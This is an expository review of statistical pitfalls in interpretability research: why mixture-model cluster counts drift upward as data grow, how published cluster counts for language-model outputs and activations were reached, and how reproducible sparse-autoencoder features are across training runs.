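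In *Mixture Models with a Prior on the Number of Components*, Miller and Harrison (2015) show that if the data come from a finite mixture of the assumed kind, the posterior almost always settles on the true number of components as the data grow. A popular alternative, the Dirichlet process mixture, assumes infinitely many components and tends to add tiny extra clusters. In their test on data from three Gaussians, the finite mixture settled on three components, while the Dirichlet process count stayed too high. They warn, however, that the count is meaningful only to the extent that the assumed component shape is right.

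Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved what happens when it is even slightly wrong. As the data grow, the posterior probability of every fixed K goes to zero, including that of the true K. The posterior may look sharply peaked at any one sample size, but the peak keeps moving to higher counts. The theorem has the following conditions:

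- The points are independent draws from one distribution, which is not itself a finite mixture of the assumed components.
- Mixtures of the assumed components can approximate that distribution as closely as desired, and the prior gives some probability to every such neighbourhood. Closeness here means relative entropy, the extra nats per point from using the mixture's code instead of the ideal one.
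- Similar parameters give similar components, and no two different finite mixtures give the same distribution.
- If a component's parameters run off to extreme values, the component becomes either infinitely flat or infinitely narrow.

Cai and colleagues showed that Gaussians with free means and covariance matrices meet the last two conditions.

The proof first uses a classical result that, under the second condition, the posterior concentrates on mixtures very close to the true distribution. It then shows that mixtures with at most K components cannot get arbitrarily close. Suppose a sequence of them did. If their parameters stayed within bounds, the sequence would have a limit with at most K components that equaled the true distribution, which the first condition rules out. If some parameters did not stay within bounds, part of the mixture would become infinitely flat or narrow, and the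 sequence could not approach the true distribution. All mixtures with K or fewer components therefore stay at least some fixed distance from the true distribution, so their total posterior probability goes to zero as the amount of data grows.

Setting a maximum K does not solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the maximum. Cai and colleagues also tested very small errors of shape by drawing 99% of the points from two Gaussians and 1% from a double-exponential distribution. The estimated count still grew with the sample size.

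Their two real examples were gene expression datasets. One had 3,008 mouse brain cells with 558 genes, from the same source as Chaumeny and colleagues' data, and the other had 203 lung tissue samples with 1,543 genes. They fitted diagonal Gaussians to nested subsets of each dataset, in increasing size. The posterior matched the known number of groups in small subsets, such as 100 of the mouse cells, but shifted to higher counts as they added data, so a researcher who had stopped at 100 cells would have reported the right number by luck.

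### Why activations fall under the theorem

Language-model activations almost certainly meet the condition on shape. A feature that is off for most tokens and present in varying amounts for the rest produces a sharp edge that no finite mixture of Gaussians can reproduce exactly. Such a mixture also can't exactly reproduce curved arrangements, such as the circle for the days of the week, or coordinates with heavy tails. But Gaussian mixtures can approximate almost any smooth distribution, so the second condition probably holds too.

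Keeping one token per document meets the independence condition. Using all the tokens would make the data term of the description length count a million related tokens as a million separate pieces of evidence.

The clearest exception is exact repetition, such as when two texts start with the same word and their first tokens have the same activation. A set of identical vectors has no density, so the theorem's second condition fails. The cluster count is still unreliable, because a Gaussian can shrink onto the repeated vector until its probability density there is arbitrarily high. Researchers have to delete the repeated vectors or set a minimum variance.

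The theorem describes what happens as the sample grows without limit and doesn't give a rate, so it does not show that the count from a particular sample is badly wrong. Chaumeny and colleagues tested this with 10,000 artificial points from four Gaussian clusters, fitting components with diagonal covariance that could not match one of the clusters. Their most consistent way of summarising the fits usually gave seven clusters, because it took four components to cover the mismatched one. They consider such errors moderate, since the extra components mostly split real clusters instead of mixing them. However, they tested only components that were too simple, and only in a few dimensions.

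### Allowing for a small misfit

One remedy is to stop treating small departures from the model as evidence. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, assume that the recorded data are a slightly distorted version of data that fit the model. Instead of conditioning on the exact data, they condition on the model having produced something close to it. If closeness means relative entropy and the expected distortion is 1/α, the result is approximately a *power posterior*, in which the researcher raises the probability of the data to a power below 1. This has the same effect as replacing n with

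n′ = 1 / (1/n + 1/α)

which never exceeds α. In their coin example, they wanted to tolerate an error of 0.02 in the chance of heads, which gives α = 1,250. A million tosses then count as about 1,248. When the observed share of heads was 51%, the ordinary posterior eventually rejected a fair coin, while the coarsened one did not. When the share was 56%, both rejected it.

They also fitted Gaussians to data from two skewed groups. The ordinary count grew with the sample, while the coarsened count settled at two. In the two-interval example, a third Gaussian shortens the total description only when there are at least about 200 points, so any α between roughly 10 and 200 keeps the count at two however large the sample. *Coarsened mixtures of hierarchical skew normal kernels for flow cytometry analyses* (2020) applied the method to measurements of very many cells, whose groups also do not fit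 standard shapes.

Coarsening is harder to use in high dimensions because relative entropy adds up across independent dimensions. A misfit of 0.01 nats in each of 768 dimensions comes to 7.7 nats. Setting α to the reciprocal of that total gives 0.13, so the whole table would count for less than one data point. A researcher would have to reduce the number of dimensions first or measure the misfit in another way.

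Li and colleagues set the tolerance for each component instead. For every K, they fit the mixture, compare each component with the points assigned to it, and add up only the part of each discrepancy that exceeds a tolerance ρ. They choose the smallest K with the lowest total. In the two-interval data, a single Gaussian differs from the true distribution by 1.66 bits per point, while one Gaussian per interval differs by 0.25. Any ρ between these values gives two clusters at any large sample size. Li and colleagues proved that the method finds the right count for mixtures if ρ is right and every smaller K fits clearly worse. As with α, the researcher's choice of ρ can change the count.

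### Merging components

Another option is to fit a mixture with as many Gaussians as needed, then merge those that describe the same group. This suits the finding that extra components mostly split real clusters. Chaumeny and colleagues cite a method by Guha and colleagues that merges small extra components and provably recovers the right count, but its threshold depends on a theoretical rate that researchers must work out for each kind of model.

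A merging rule should use the data as well as the fitted model. When two Gaussians share one of the intervals, the points are evenly spread, but the fitted density halfway between the two centres is 37% lower than at its peaks, which looks like a gap between two groups. Counting held-out points near the midpoint, as in the boundary check for k-means, would show that the two components belong together.

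### Reporting a curve instead of a number

Researchers can also report how K changes with the sample size n. They can fit the same kind of mixture to nested sets of, for example, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million activations, sampled by document, and plot the chosen K against n. A curve that levels off suggests that the component shape fits the clusters well enough for the count to be meaningful at that scale. A steady rise suggests that the extra components are making up for a poor fit in shape. Comparisons between layers or models should use the same n and the same kind of component, because otherwise the difference in counts may come from the settings.

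One can also treat K as a resolution and report how many bits per point each added component saves. When Gaussians are fitted to the two intervals, the second component saves 1.40 bits per point, while the third and fourth save only 0.055 each. These savings hardly change as the sample grows, although the K with the shortest total message does. They distinguish the gap between the intervals, which the second component captures, from later corrections to the Gaussian shape, even when the criterion chooses four or more components.

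## How published cluster counts for language models were reached

Published cluster counts for language models range from two into the thousands, partly because researchers use different criteria to set them. Some counts are estimates of how many dense groups the points form. Others are the numbers of clusters that best match human labels or work best for a later task, and some were simply chosen for convenience.

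### Do answers about time form two clusters?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (*Artificial Hivemind*, 2025) asked 25 language models 50 times each for a metaphor about time. They turned the 1,250 answers into text embeddings and used PCA to plot them in two dimensions. The plot showed a large group of answers comparing time to a river and a smaller group comparing it to a weaver. The paper originally called these "just two primary clusters", and its current version calls them "two visually prominent regions in the 2D projection". Jiang and colleagues took the count of two from the plot, without using a clustering algorithm or a rule for choosing K.

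A separate OpenAI model computed the embeddings from the finished answers, so the count describes what the 25 models wrote. The models' internal activations could have a different number of clusters. However, the same methods are used on activations, and few other published counts have been re-analyzed in such detail.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors about 12 topics, 50 times per topic, and collected 9,000 answers. They also re-analysed 2,150 answers about time from 43 models, shared by Jiang and colleagues. The first two principal components explained 25–41% of the variance in the new answers and 18–19% in the shared ones, so a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the variation.

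They then estimated K in three ways, using embeddings from Google's EmbeddingGemma shortened to 128 or 256 dimensions:

- **BIC** chose the number of components in a mixture model for points on a sphere. Each component is a round patch with the same spread in every direction.
- **HDBSCAN**, a relative of DBSCAN, looked for dense groups at many radii at once. It ignored groups of fewer than 15 answers.
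- **The spectral gap** came from a network that links each answer to its 20 nearest neighbours. If the network falls into K separate pieces, a matrix that describes the links has K eigenvalues equal to zero. A few links between the pieces make these eigenvalues slightly larger, so the method looks for the biggest jump and counts the eigenvalues below it.

| Method | New answers, 750 per topic | Shared answers, all 2,150 | Shared answers, samples of 750 |
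|---|---|---|---|
| BIC, 128 dimensions | 22–41 | 42 | 16–18 |
| BIC, 256 dimensions | 20–52 | 44 | – |
| HDBSCAN | 6–17 | 5 | 2–3 |
| Spectral gap | 4–23 | 4 | 1–3 |

Schaeffer and colleagues emphasise that all three methods find more than two clusters, rather than any exact count. This holds for the full sets of answers, but in the smaller samples of shared answers, two of the three methods give results that include a count of two. Schaeffer and colleagues think these two methods merged neighbouring clusters in the smaller samples.

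### Why the three methods disagree

BIC gives the highest counts because it adds components when their assumed shape fits the data poorly, even where no gap separates the clusters. Such counts grow with the amount of data, and the shared answers fit this pattern. The full set has 2.9 times as many answers as the samples and about 2.5 times as many clusters. The samples also cover only 15 models, compared with 43 in the full set, which may explain some of the difference in cluster counts.

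BIC can also be nearly flat around its optimum. For one set of 650 answers about time, K = 32, 66 and 67 had BIC values within 1,200 of one another. Each component has about 129 parameters, so going from 32 components to 66 adds a penalty of about 28,000. The better fit almost exactly cancels this penalty, so the data provide little basis for preferring either count.

The HDBSCAN count depends on the smallest group that the researcher allows. Schaeffer and colleagues varied this setting and reported the median count over the 12 topics:

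| Smallest group allowed | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of clusters | 32.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 6 | 4 |

In each column, the minimum size multiplied by the count is between 155 and 200, so doubling the minimum size roughly halves the count. If the answers formed a few large, clearly separate groups, the count would stay the same over much of this range. The steady fall suggests groups of many sizes, with no natural cutoff.

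The spectral gap similarly depends on the number of neighbours. If every answer links to 20 others, a group of 20 or fewer must have links to the outside and can't form a separate piece. With 50 neighbours, the spectral method finds two clusters in the full set of shared answers, as does HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of 50. Small changes in the data can also change the count. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 13 of their models for a metaphor "involving" time instead of "about" time, the spectral count fell from 13 to eight, while HDBSCAN found ten clusters both times.

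A null reference with a single dense centre and a diffuse edge would provide a baseline for all three counts.

### Reading the answers instead

The best evidence against two clusters comes from the text of the answers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model, Claude Fable 5, record everything each answer compared time to. In the new answers, 80.5% used a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver. The shares total more than 100% because 132 of the 750 answers contained more than one metaphor. Among the 617 answers with only one, 85.1% used a river, and no other image exceeded 5.2%.

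The shared answers had one dominant image and several rare ones: 90.2% used a river, 4.5% a thief and 3.3% something woven. In 198 of 200 answers, a second instance of the model, which saw only the text, agreed on whether a river was present.

The answers with a single metaphor use one very common image and several rare ones. Their *effective number* of images, meaning the number of equally common images that would have the same entropy, is 1.86, which could be mistaken for evidence of two clusters.

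The labels also help explain the BIC count of 31 for the new answers about time. Claude Fable 5 found 49 different points made with the river image, such as that no moment can be kept, so some of the 31 clusters are probably different versions of the river metaphor. Whether to count these as one cluster or many depends on whether the researcher wants to count images or points.

The original plot used neither set of answers. The 43 models in the shared set are all open-weight. Weavers were more common in the new answers, which came from commercial models, than in the shared set, so they may also have been more common in the plot.

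Much of the original claim about similarity still holds. Jiang and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same question was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. They found averages of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of different models. Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar within-model average, 0.805, in their new answers.

They object to the comparison with answers to unrelated questions, whose similarity is only about 0.1. Answers to the same question had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, and 20–32% of those pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61.2% of all same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, so some excess similarity remains. Neither study measured how similar people's answers would be, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity. Time was also one of the least varied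 of the 12 topics, which makes it a favourable example for the original claim.

### Fifty clusters from a bend in a curve

Researchers studying internal activations often need a set of groups to work with and care less about the exact number. In *AlgoTrace*, Lippl, McGee and colleagues (2026) looked for the basic steps Microsoft's Phi-4 uses in reasoning. They recorded activations at layer 17 while the model worked on problems such as finding a short route through several cities, then ran k-means on those activations with K = 50.

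They chose 50 partly by the *elbow method*, which plots the within-cluster sum of squares against K and looks for the point where the curve flattens. Their plot ran from K = 5 to K = 100. However, data without clusters also produce a bend, and its position depends on the range plotted. For points spread evenly over a square, the sum of squares falls roughly as 1/K. One common rule places the elbow where the curve is farthest from the straight line between its ends. For this curve, that is at the square root of the product of the smallest and largest K. The elbow is therefore at 22 for a plot from 5 to 100, and at 71 for a plot from 5 to 1,000.

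Lippl and colleagues also checked whether their results depended on K. For each response, they counted how many of its tokens fell into each cluster, and used these counts to measure how different any two responses were. The differences measured at K = 50 and K = 100 correlated above 0.98. This is good evidence that comparisons between responses do not depend on which of the two values is used, but it gives no reason to prefer 50 to 100. Fits to different numbers of responses also agreed closely, but this would be expected in large samples even if K were wrong.

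The researchers' strongest evidence comes from tests of individual clusters. They averaged the output of selected attention heads over a cluster's tokens to get a vector, then added that vector to the model's activations as it worked. The vector from a cluster linked to always visiting the nearest city raised the share of such routes by 56.1%, and the vector from a cluster linked to proposing routes raised the number of distinct routes by 143.9%.

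These are the best results over several layers and strengths. At one fixed setting, the first vector raised its share by only 0.7%, while the second still raised the number of routes by 58.4%. Lippl and colleagues suggest that the right level of detail is one at which adding a vector can produce the corresponding behaviour. Researchers could turn this into a rule for choosing K by testing every cluster at several values of K, but Lippl and colleagues tested only a handful.

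### Twelve clusters and 77% noise

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b as it moved through a small grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They averaged the layer-15 activations over each sentence of the model's reasoning and sampled 25,000 of the 153,622 sentences. They then kept 100 principal components, which explained 77.84% of the variance, scaled the vectors to unit length and ran k-means with K = 12.

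HDBSCAN left 77.1% of the sentences unassigned. Okcu and colleagues preferred k-means because it assigns every sentence and scored better on the Calinski–Harabasz index, which compares the spread between clusters with the spread within them. That index favours k-means, which minimises the spread within clusters. Okcu and colleagues give no criterion for choosing 12 clusters. The HDBSCAN result depends on its settings, but it suggests that most sentences lie outside any dense group. If so, many of the k-means boundaries divide a continuous cloud of points.

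The clusters also matched the sentences' content only weakly. Their normalised mutual information with labels such as "solving" and "concluding" was 0.131, on a scale where 1 means identical groupings, so Okcu and colleagues refer to the clusters by number.

The partition was still useful for detecting change. One cluster contained 14.0% of the sentences at which the model settled on its next move, compared with 5.9% of sentences at similar positions in the same reasoning. The clusters must be fixed for this comparison, but they don't have to be natural groups. Repeating it with, for example, eight and 20 clusters would show whether the finding depends on K.

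### Matching human labels

Human labels offer another way to choose K. In *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026) gave seven language models 36,308 Reddit comments that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They asked each model to identify the emotion, recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, and ran k-means on the activations for every K from 2 to 35.

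They measured agreement with the labels by adjusted mutual information (AMI), then found the smallest number of clusters (K) that reached 95% of the highest agreement. They did this for the 28 original labels and for two coarser versions of them.

| Human labels | Clusters needed, across the seven models |
|---|---|
| 28 emotions, including neutral | 13–17 |
| 7 emotion families | 3–6 |
| 4 kinds of sentiment | 2–4 |

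The same activations therefore give different counts depending on how finely people label the comments. A result of 15 doesn't mean that a model has 15 emotion clusters, because even the highest AMI with the 28 labels was only 0.171 to 0.213. Rare labels can also lower the count. A separate cluster for grief would hardly change the score, because only 39 comments express grief, while 12,823 are neutral.

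Without the labels, the silhouette score was highest at K = 2 in all seven models. The two clusters separated positive from negative comments with a balanced accuracy of 78–84%. However, k-means also cuts a single elongated cloud of points in half, so this result could reflect a gradual scale from negative to positive rather than two separate groups.

The activations still contained finer distinctions. Simple linear classifiers predicted the 28 labels with an average F1 score of 0.36 to 0.40, where 1 is perfect. Iyer and colleagues suggest that emotions may be arranged continuously or hierarchically, which k-means would describe poorly. A low cluster count is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a distinction.

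The recording method also affected AMI. In the smallest model, the highest AMI was 0.106 when the input was only the comment and 0.171 when the prompt included a question about emotion. Averaging over the comment's tokens instead of using the final position reduced the highest AMI to 0.045.

### The most useful number

For some purposes, the best number of clusters (K) is well above the number of human categories. In *Cluster Validation Indices as Self-Supervised Objectives for Text Representation Learning*, Bhaumik, dos Santos and colleagues (2026) grouped about 18,800 newsgroup posts with k-means, then retrained BERT, an older language model, to place each post closer to its own cluster's centre than to the next nearest centre. They then froze the model and tested how well a linear classifier could use its output to sort other texts into known classes.

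| Classification task | Classes | Best K | Clusters per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of question | 6 | 150 | 25 |
| Web snippets | 8 | 120 | 15 |
| Programming questions | 20 | 200 | 10 |

Bhaumik and colleagues explain that too few clusters pull unrelated topics towards the same centre, while too many split a topic into near-duplicates, so the model learns nothing from moving a post away from the next centre. Extra clusters do less harm here than in a comparison with human labels, because AMI penalises splitting a class, whereas the linear classifier takes the retrained vectors as input, not the clusters.

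The best K stays between 120 and 200 across the three tasks, even though the number of classes more than triples, and accuracy changes little around each peak. These results support a K in the low hundreds for the newsgroup posts rather than a fixed ratio of clusters to classes. Ten or more clusters per class is not a general rule, because the clusters come from those posts and the classes from other texts.

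## Measuring whether learned features recur across training runs

Like k-means, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can give different results from different random starts. Researchers usually reduce the disagreement between clusterings to one score for each K, but they can score each SAE feature separately by checking whether another run contains a feature that points in nearly the same direction. Published shares of recurring features range from under 2% to over 80%, partly because the SAEs differ and researchers count matches in different ways.

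### Matching two dictionaries

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Train several SAEs on the same activations with the same settings, changing only the seed.
2. Scale every decoder column to length 1, so that the dot product of two columns is their cosine similarity.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between every feature in one dictionary and every feature in the other.
4. Pair each feature in the first dictionary with one in the second. Features have no fixed order, so feature 12 in one run may correspond to feature 9,401 in another.
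5. Count a pair as a match if its cosine similarity reaches a threshold, which is usually 0.7.

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched features can differ considerably. Two features that each match a third can be at right angles to each other. The research group EleutherAI says in a blog post that it chose 0.7 as the threshold because this excluded over 99% of the features whose encoder and decoder directions were matched to different partners.

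### How high cosines get by chance

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports that two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.035. The activations of the small language model Pythia-70M have this many dimensions. Matching picks the best of many candidates, so the chance level for a match is higher. The largest of n random cosines in d dimensions is rarely much above √(2 ln n / d). For 8,192 features in 512 dimensions, this formula gives 0.19, and the typical largest cosine is about 0.17. Random directions would almost never reach a cosine of 0.7.

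Trained dictionaries can produce many more accidental matches if their features lie in the same few dimensions. Suppose that 100 features in each run point in random directions within one shared ten-dimensional subspace. A given pair has a 0.8% chance of reaching a cosine similarity of 0.7, but each feature has 100 candidates, so more than half of the features would have a match by chance.

The shared vector that makes raw activations look alike can also inflate these cosines. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered activations from Pythia-160M and found that the average cosine between the k-means centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean activation. Dictionary entries that stay close to the mean activation would therefore look similar across runs regardless of what the SAEs had learned.

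### One-to-one or best-match pairing

The Hungarian algorithm pairs features one-to-one across two dictionaries so that their total cosine similarity is as high as possible. Best-match pairing pairs each feature with its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, so several features can have the same match.

Suppose that features A1 and A2 in one run have cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 with feature B1 in another run, and of 0.3 and 0.1 with B2. Under best-match pairing, A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and both count as matched. One-to-one pairing uses the assignment with the highest total cosine. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.0, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.1. The second total is higher, so only A2 counts as matched, even though A1 is closer to B1.

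Such conflicts seem to be uncommon in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found that 97.8% of the features matched under at least one of the two rules were matched under both. Best-match pairing also takes much less computation than the Hungarian algorithm, whose running time grows with the cube of the dictionary size. EleutherAI needed eight hours and over 300 GB of memory to match two dictionaries of 131,000 features with the Hungarian algorithm.

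### Comparing encoders as well as decoders

Comparing only decoder directions ignores what each feature responds to, which depends on its encoder direction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) therefore ran the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoders and once on the decoders. They counted a feature as shared only if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

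This stricter rule can greatly reduce the share of features that count as recurring. Jedryszek and Crook trained SAEs on images of handwritten digits and found that 48% of features had a decoder match in another run, but only 1.7% passed the encoder-and-decoder test. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that the encoder and decoder pairings can select the same partner even when both cosines are low, so agreement on a partner is not enough by itself.

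Researchers can also compare features by when they are active. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, proved that this method can disagree completely with the decoder comparison, even when both SAEs reconstruct every activation exactly. For example, each SAE might use the same direction for two features, one active in French text and the other in English. The French feature in one run and the English feature in the other would have a decoder cosine of 1 but never be active together.

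Suvorikova and colleagues also cover features that one run splits into several. If a second run replaces a feature with two equally strong ones that are never active together, the original has an activation similarity of √½, or about 0.71, with each. With three equal parts, the similarity is 0.58. A one-to-one pairing can match the original to at most one of the parts. The researchers instead use a *transport plan*. They give each feature a weight based on its average squared activation and spread that weight over similar features in the other dictionary. In the two-way split, half of the original feature's weight goes to each part.

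Two matched features may still affect the network differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) found that removing one feature had nearly the same effect as removing the other for 12% to 70% of matched pairs in image-processing networks.

### Thirty per cent shared in Llama 3 8B

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one of the feedforward networks in Meta's Llama 3 8B. Two runs that differed only in their starting weights shared 30% of their features. The share was 42% for a smaller SAE with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M using 8 billion tokens.

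The researchers then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each run, only about 1% would match none of the eight, because 0.58⁸ is 0.013. The features must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. The share without a counterpart fell slowly as the researchers added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some features would never have one.

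Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and for SAEs with more active features per activation, and longer training increased it. In GPT-2, SAEs trained with the older penalty on the sum of coefficients overlapped more than TopK SAEs. In Pythia-160M, overlap was fairly constant across the middle layers and lower in the earliest layers and the last one.

Many unmatched features had a clear meaning, so a clear description does not show that a feature will recur. One unmatched feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A language model given only this description was 86.5% accurate at telling which texts activated the feature. The feature's assigned partner in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

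### Ninety-six runs on GPT-2

Gerasimov and colleagues used their 96 SAEs to estimate a *reappearance probability* for each feature. These were TopK SAEs for layer 7 of GPT-2, each trained on a billion tokens. For each feature in one run, the anchor, the researchers counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

reappearance probability ≈ (runs with a match) / 95

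The average probability that a feature recurred across runs was about 0.75. A feature counted as stable if its probability of recurring was at least 0.95 and unstable if it was at most 0.05. With 64 active features, 52% were stable and 10% unstable. The remaining 38% must have averaged about 0.6 to produce the overall average, so a sizeable minority recurred in some runs but not others.

They also varied the type of SAE and the number of active features:

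| SAE type | Active features | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 62% | 5% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 10% |
| TopK | 80 | 50% | 12% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 62% | 3% |
| ReLU with a penalty on the coefficients | 62 | 81% | 0.3% |

These results agree with those of Paulo and Belrose on sparsity and SAE type, but the effect of dictionary size was less consistent. Increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features reduced the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M.

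The unstable share fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion training tokens.

### The effect of using only a few runs

Training 96 SAEs takes a lot of compute, so most studies use two or three. With three runs, a feature with a reappearance probability of 0.5 has a 25% chance of matching in both other runs and a 25% chance of matching in neither, so half the time it would look either fully stable or fully unstable. With 95 other runs, the standard error of its estimated probability is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 95), or about 0.05.

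The number of runs also changes what "stable" means. A feature with a 0.8 probability of matching in each other run matches in both of two other runs 64% of the time, but it would almost never reach the 91 matches out of 95 that the 0.95 cutoff requires.

The shares that Gerasimov and colleagues report make it possible to estimate how the same GPT-2 features would score under different rules:

| Rule for a stable feature | Approximate share |
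|---|---|
| A match in one other run | 75% |
| A match in both of two other runs | 65–73% |
| A match in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |

### Common features and rare ones

Features that are active more often tend to recur more reliably. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, trained three SAEs of each type on Pythia-160M and matched them one-to-one by decoder direction. For TopK SAEs with 16,384 features, the average cosine was about 0.80. It varied with how often the features were active:

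| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Paulo and Belrose also found that the rarest features usually had no counterpart in other runs, but many unmatched features were active more often than features that recurred in every run.

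Stable and unstable features also tend to respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe each feature based on texts that activated it. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%, respectively. Typical unstable features responded to words that begin with "Tor" or "Div", while stable ones responded to expressions such as "no longer" or to reflexive pronouns.

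### Predicting stability from a single run

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could identify stable features without training more SAEs. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M for each of three values of k, the number of active features. Each SAE had 8,192 features and was trained on a billion tokens. They called a feature stable if its decoder direction had a match in both of the other runs.

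| k | Stable, all features | Features active often enough to test |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64% | 97% |
| 128 | 56% | 89% |
| 256 | 3% | 21% |

At k = 256, 69% of the features never activated. About 16% of the rest were stable, so inactive features explain only part of the drop.

The researchers then trained a simple classifier on six measurements from one run, including how often a feature was active, how strongly, and how much the reconstruction error rose without it. At k = 64, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.869. This is the probability that it scores a randomly chosen stable feature above a randomly chosen unstable one, so guessing would give 0.5. Activation frequency alone gave only 0.610.

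The best single measurement, at 0.816, was *neighbour crowding*, a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more stable, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

Crowding and stability both depend on decoder cosines, so the link between them could have been a product of the geometry. The researchers checked this in two ways:

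- **Rotation.** They rotated the other dictionary at random, which kept its internal arrangement but removed any correspondence with the first. No pair then reached 0.7. They labelled the closest pairs as stable anyway, keeping the share of stable features the same, and crowding predicted these labels no better than chance.
- **Activation on the same tokens.** For stable features, the typical correlation between a feature's activations and those of its match was 0.90. For the second-best match, it was at most 0.03. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 in both other runs left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.872.

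The second check is more convincing. If both dictionaries concentrate in the same few dimensions, a random rotation also removes that overlap, so it can't rule out accidental matches there. Those matches would be unlikely to activate on the same tokens.

The AUROC probably overstates how well the classifier would sort a whole dictionary. The researchers left out features that matched in only one of the two other runs, which are the hardest to classify, as well as features that were active fewer than 100 times in 1.31 million tokens.

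The classifier also worked on other models. Without retraining, it reached an AUROC of 0.846 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M. It reached 0.772 on GPT-2 small, but only after the researchers rescaled the six measurements to suit that model. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, which is worse than chance. The classifier transferred poorly between stages of training, with an AUROC of at most 0.697 when the researchers fitted it after 50 million tokens and applied it after a billion.

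### Why the percentages are hard to compare

The main figures come from different networks, dictionary sizes and definitions of a match:

| Study | Network and dictionary size | Match required | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | Encoder and decoder, one other run | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M, 32,768 | Encoder and decoder, one other run | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, 16,384 | Decoder, 95% of other runs | 52% |
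| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 8,192 | Decoder, both other runs | 64% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia-70M, 16,384 | Decoder, another run | Under 10% |

The 30% for Llama 3 8B was measured with a stricter definition of a match and a dictionary 16 times as large as the one behind the 64% for Pythia-70M, so the difference does not show that Pythia-70M's features are twice as reproducible.

The last two rows show that training details can matter as much as the definition. Both studies used TopK SAEs at layer 3 of the same network, with a decoder threshold of 0.7. Jedryszek and Crook's dictionary was twice as large, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. The amount of training may also have contributed. In Lim and colleagues' study, the stable share of labelled features was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

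Inactive features also complicate the comparison. Counting them lowers the share of features that recur, while removing them limits the comparison to the part of the dictionary that training put to use. Differences in the number of inactive features may partly explain why studies disagree about which type of SAE is more consistent. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than SAEs with a coefficient penalty, while Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, found the reverse. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each type that gave the highest agreement, so their 0.80 is what careful tuning can achieve rather than what an ordinary run would give.

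Researchers can make their results easier to compare by reporting the average reappearance probability at several thresholds, with and without inactive features. They should also state the number of runs, the dictionary size, the number of active features and the number of training tokens.

### Changing the seed, the data or its order

All of these shares measure sensitivity to the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues gave every run the same activations in the same order. Lim and colleagues suspect that this makes features easier to match. The published shares may therefore be higher than they would be if each SAE were trained on different text.

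Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. They used the encoder-and-decoder rule to compare SAEs trained on random subsets of the activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For a TopK variant on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features matched the reference with 5 million tokens and 29% with 50 million. Even with 5 million tokens, reconstruction quality was close to the reference's, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features would recur.

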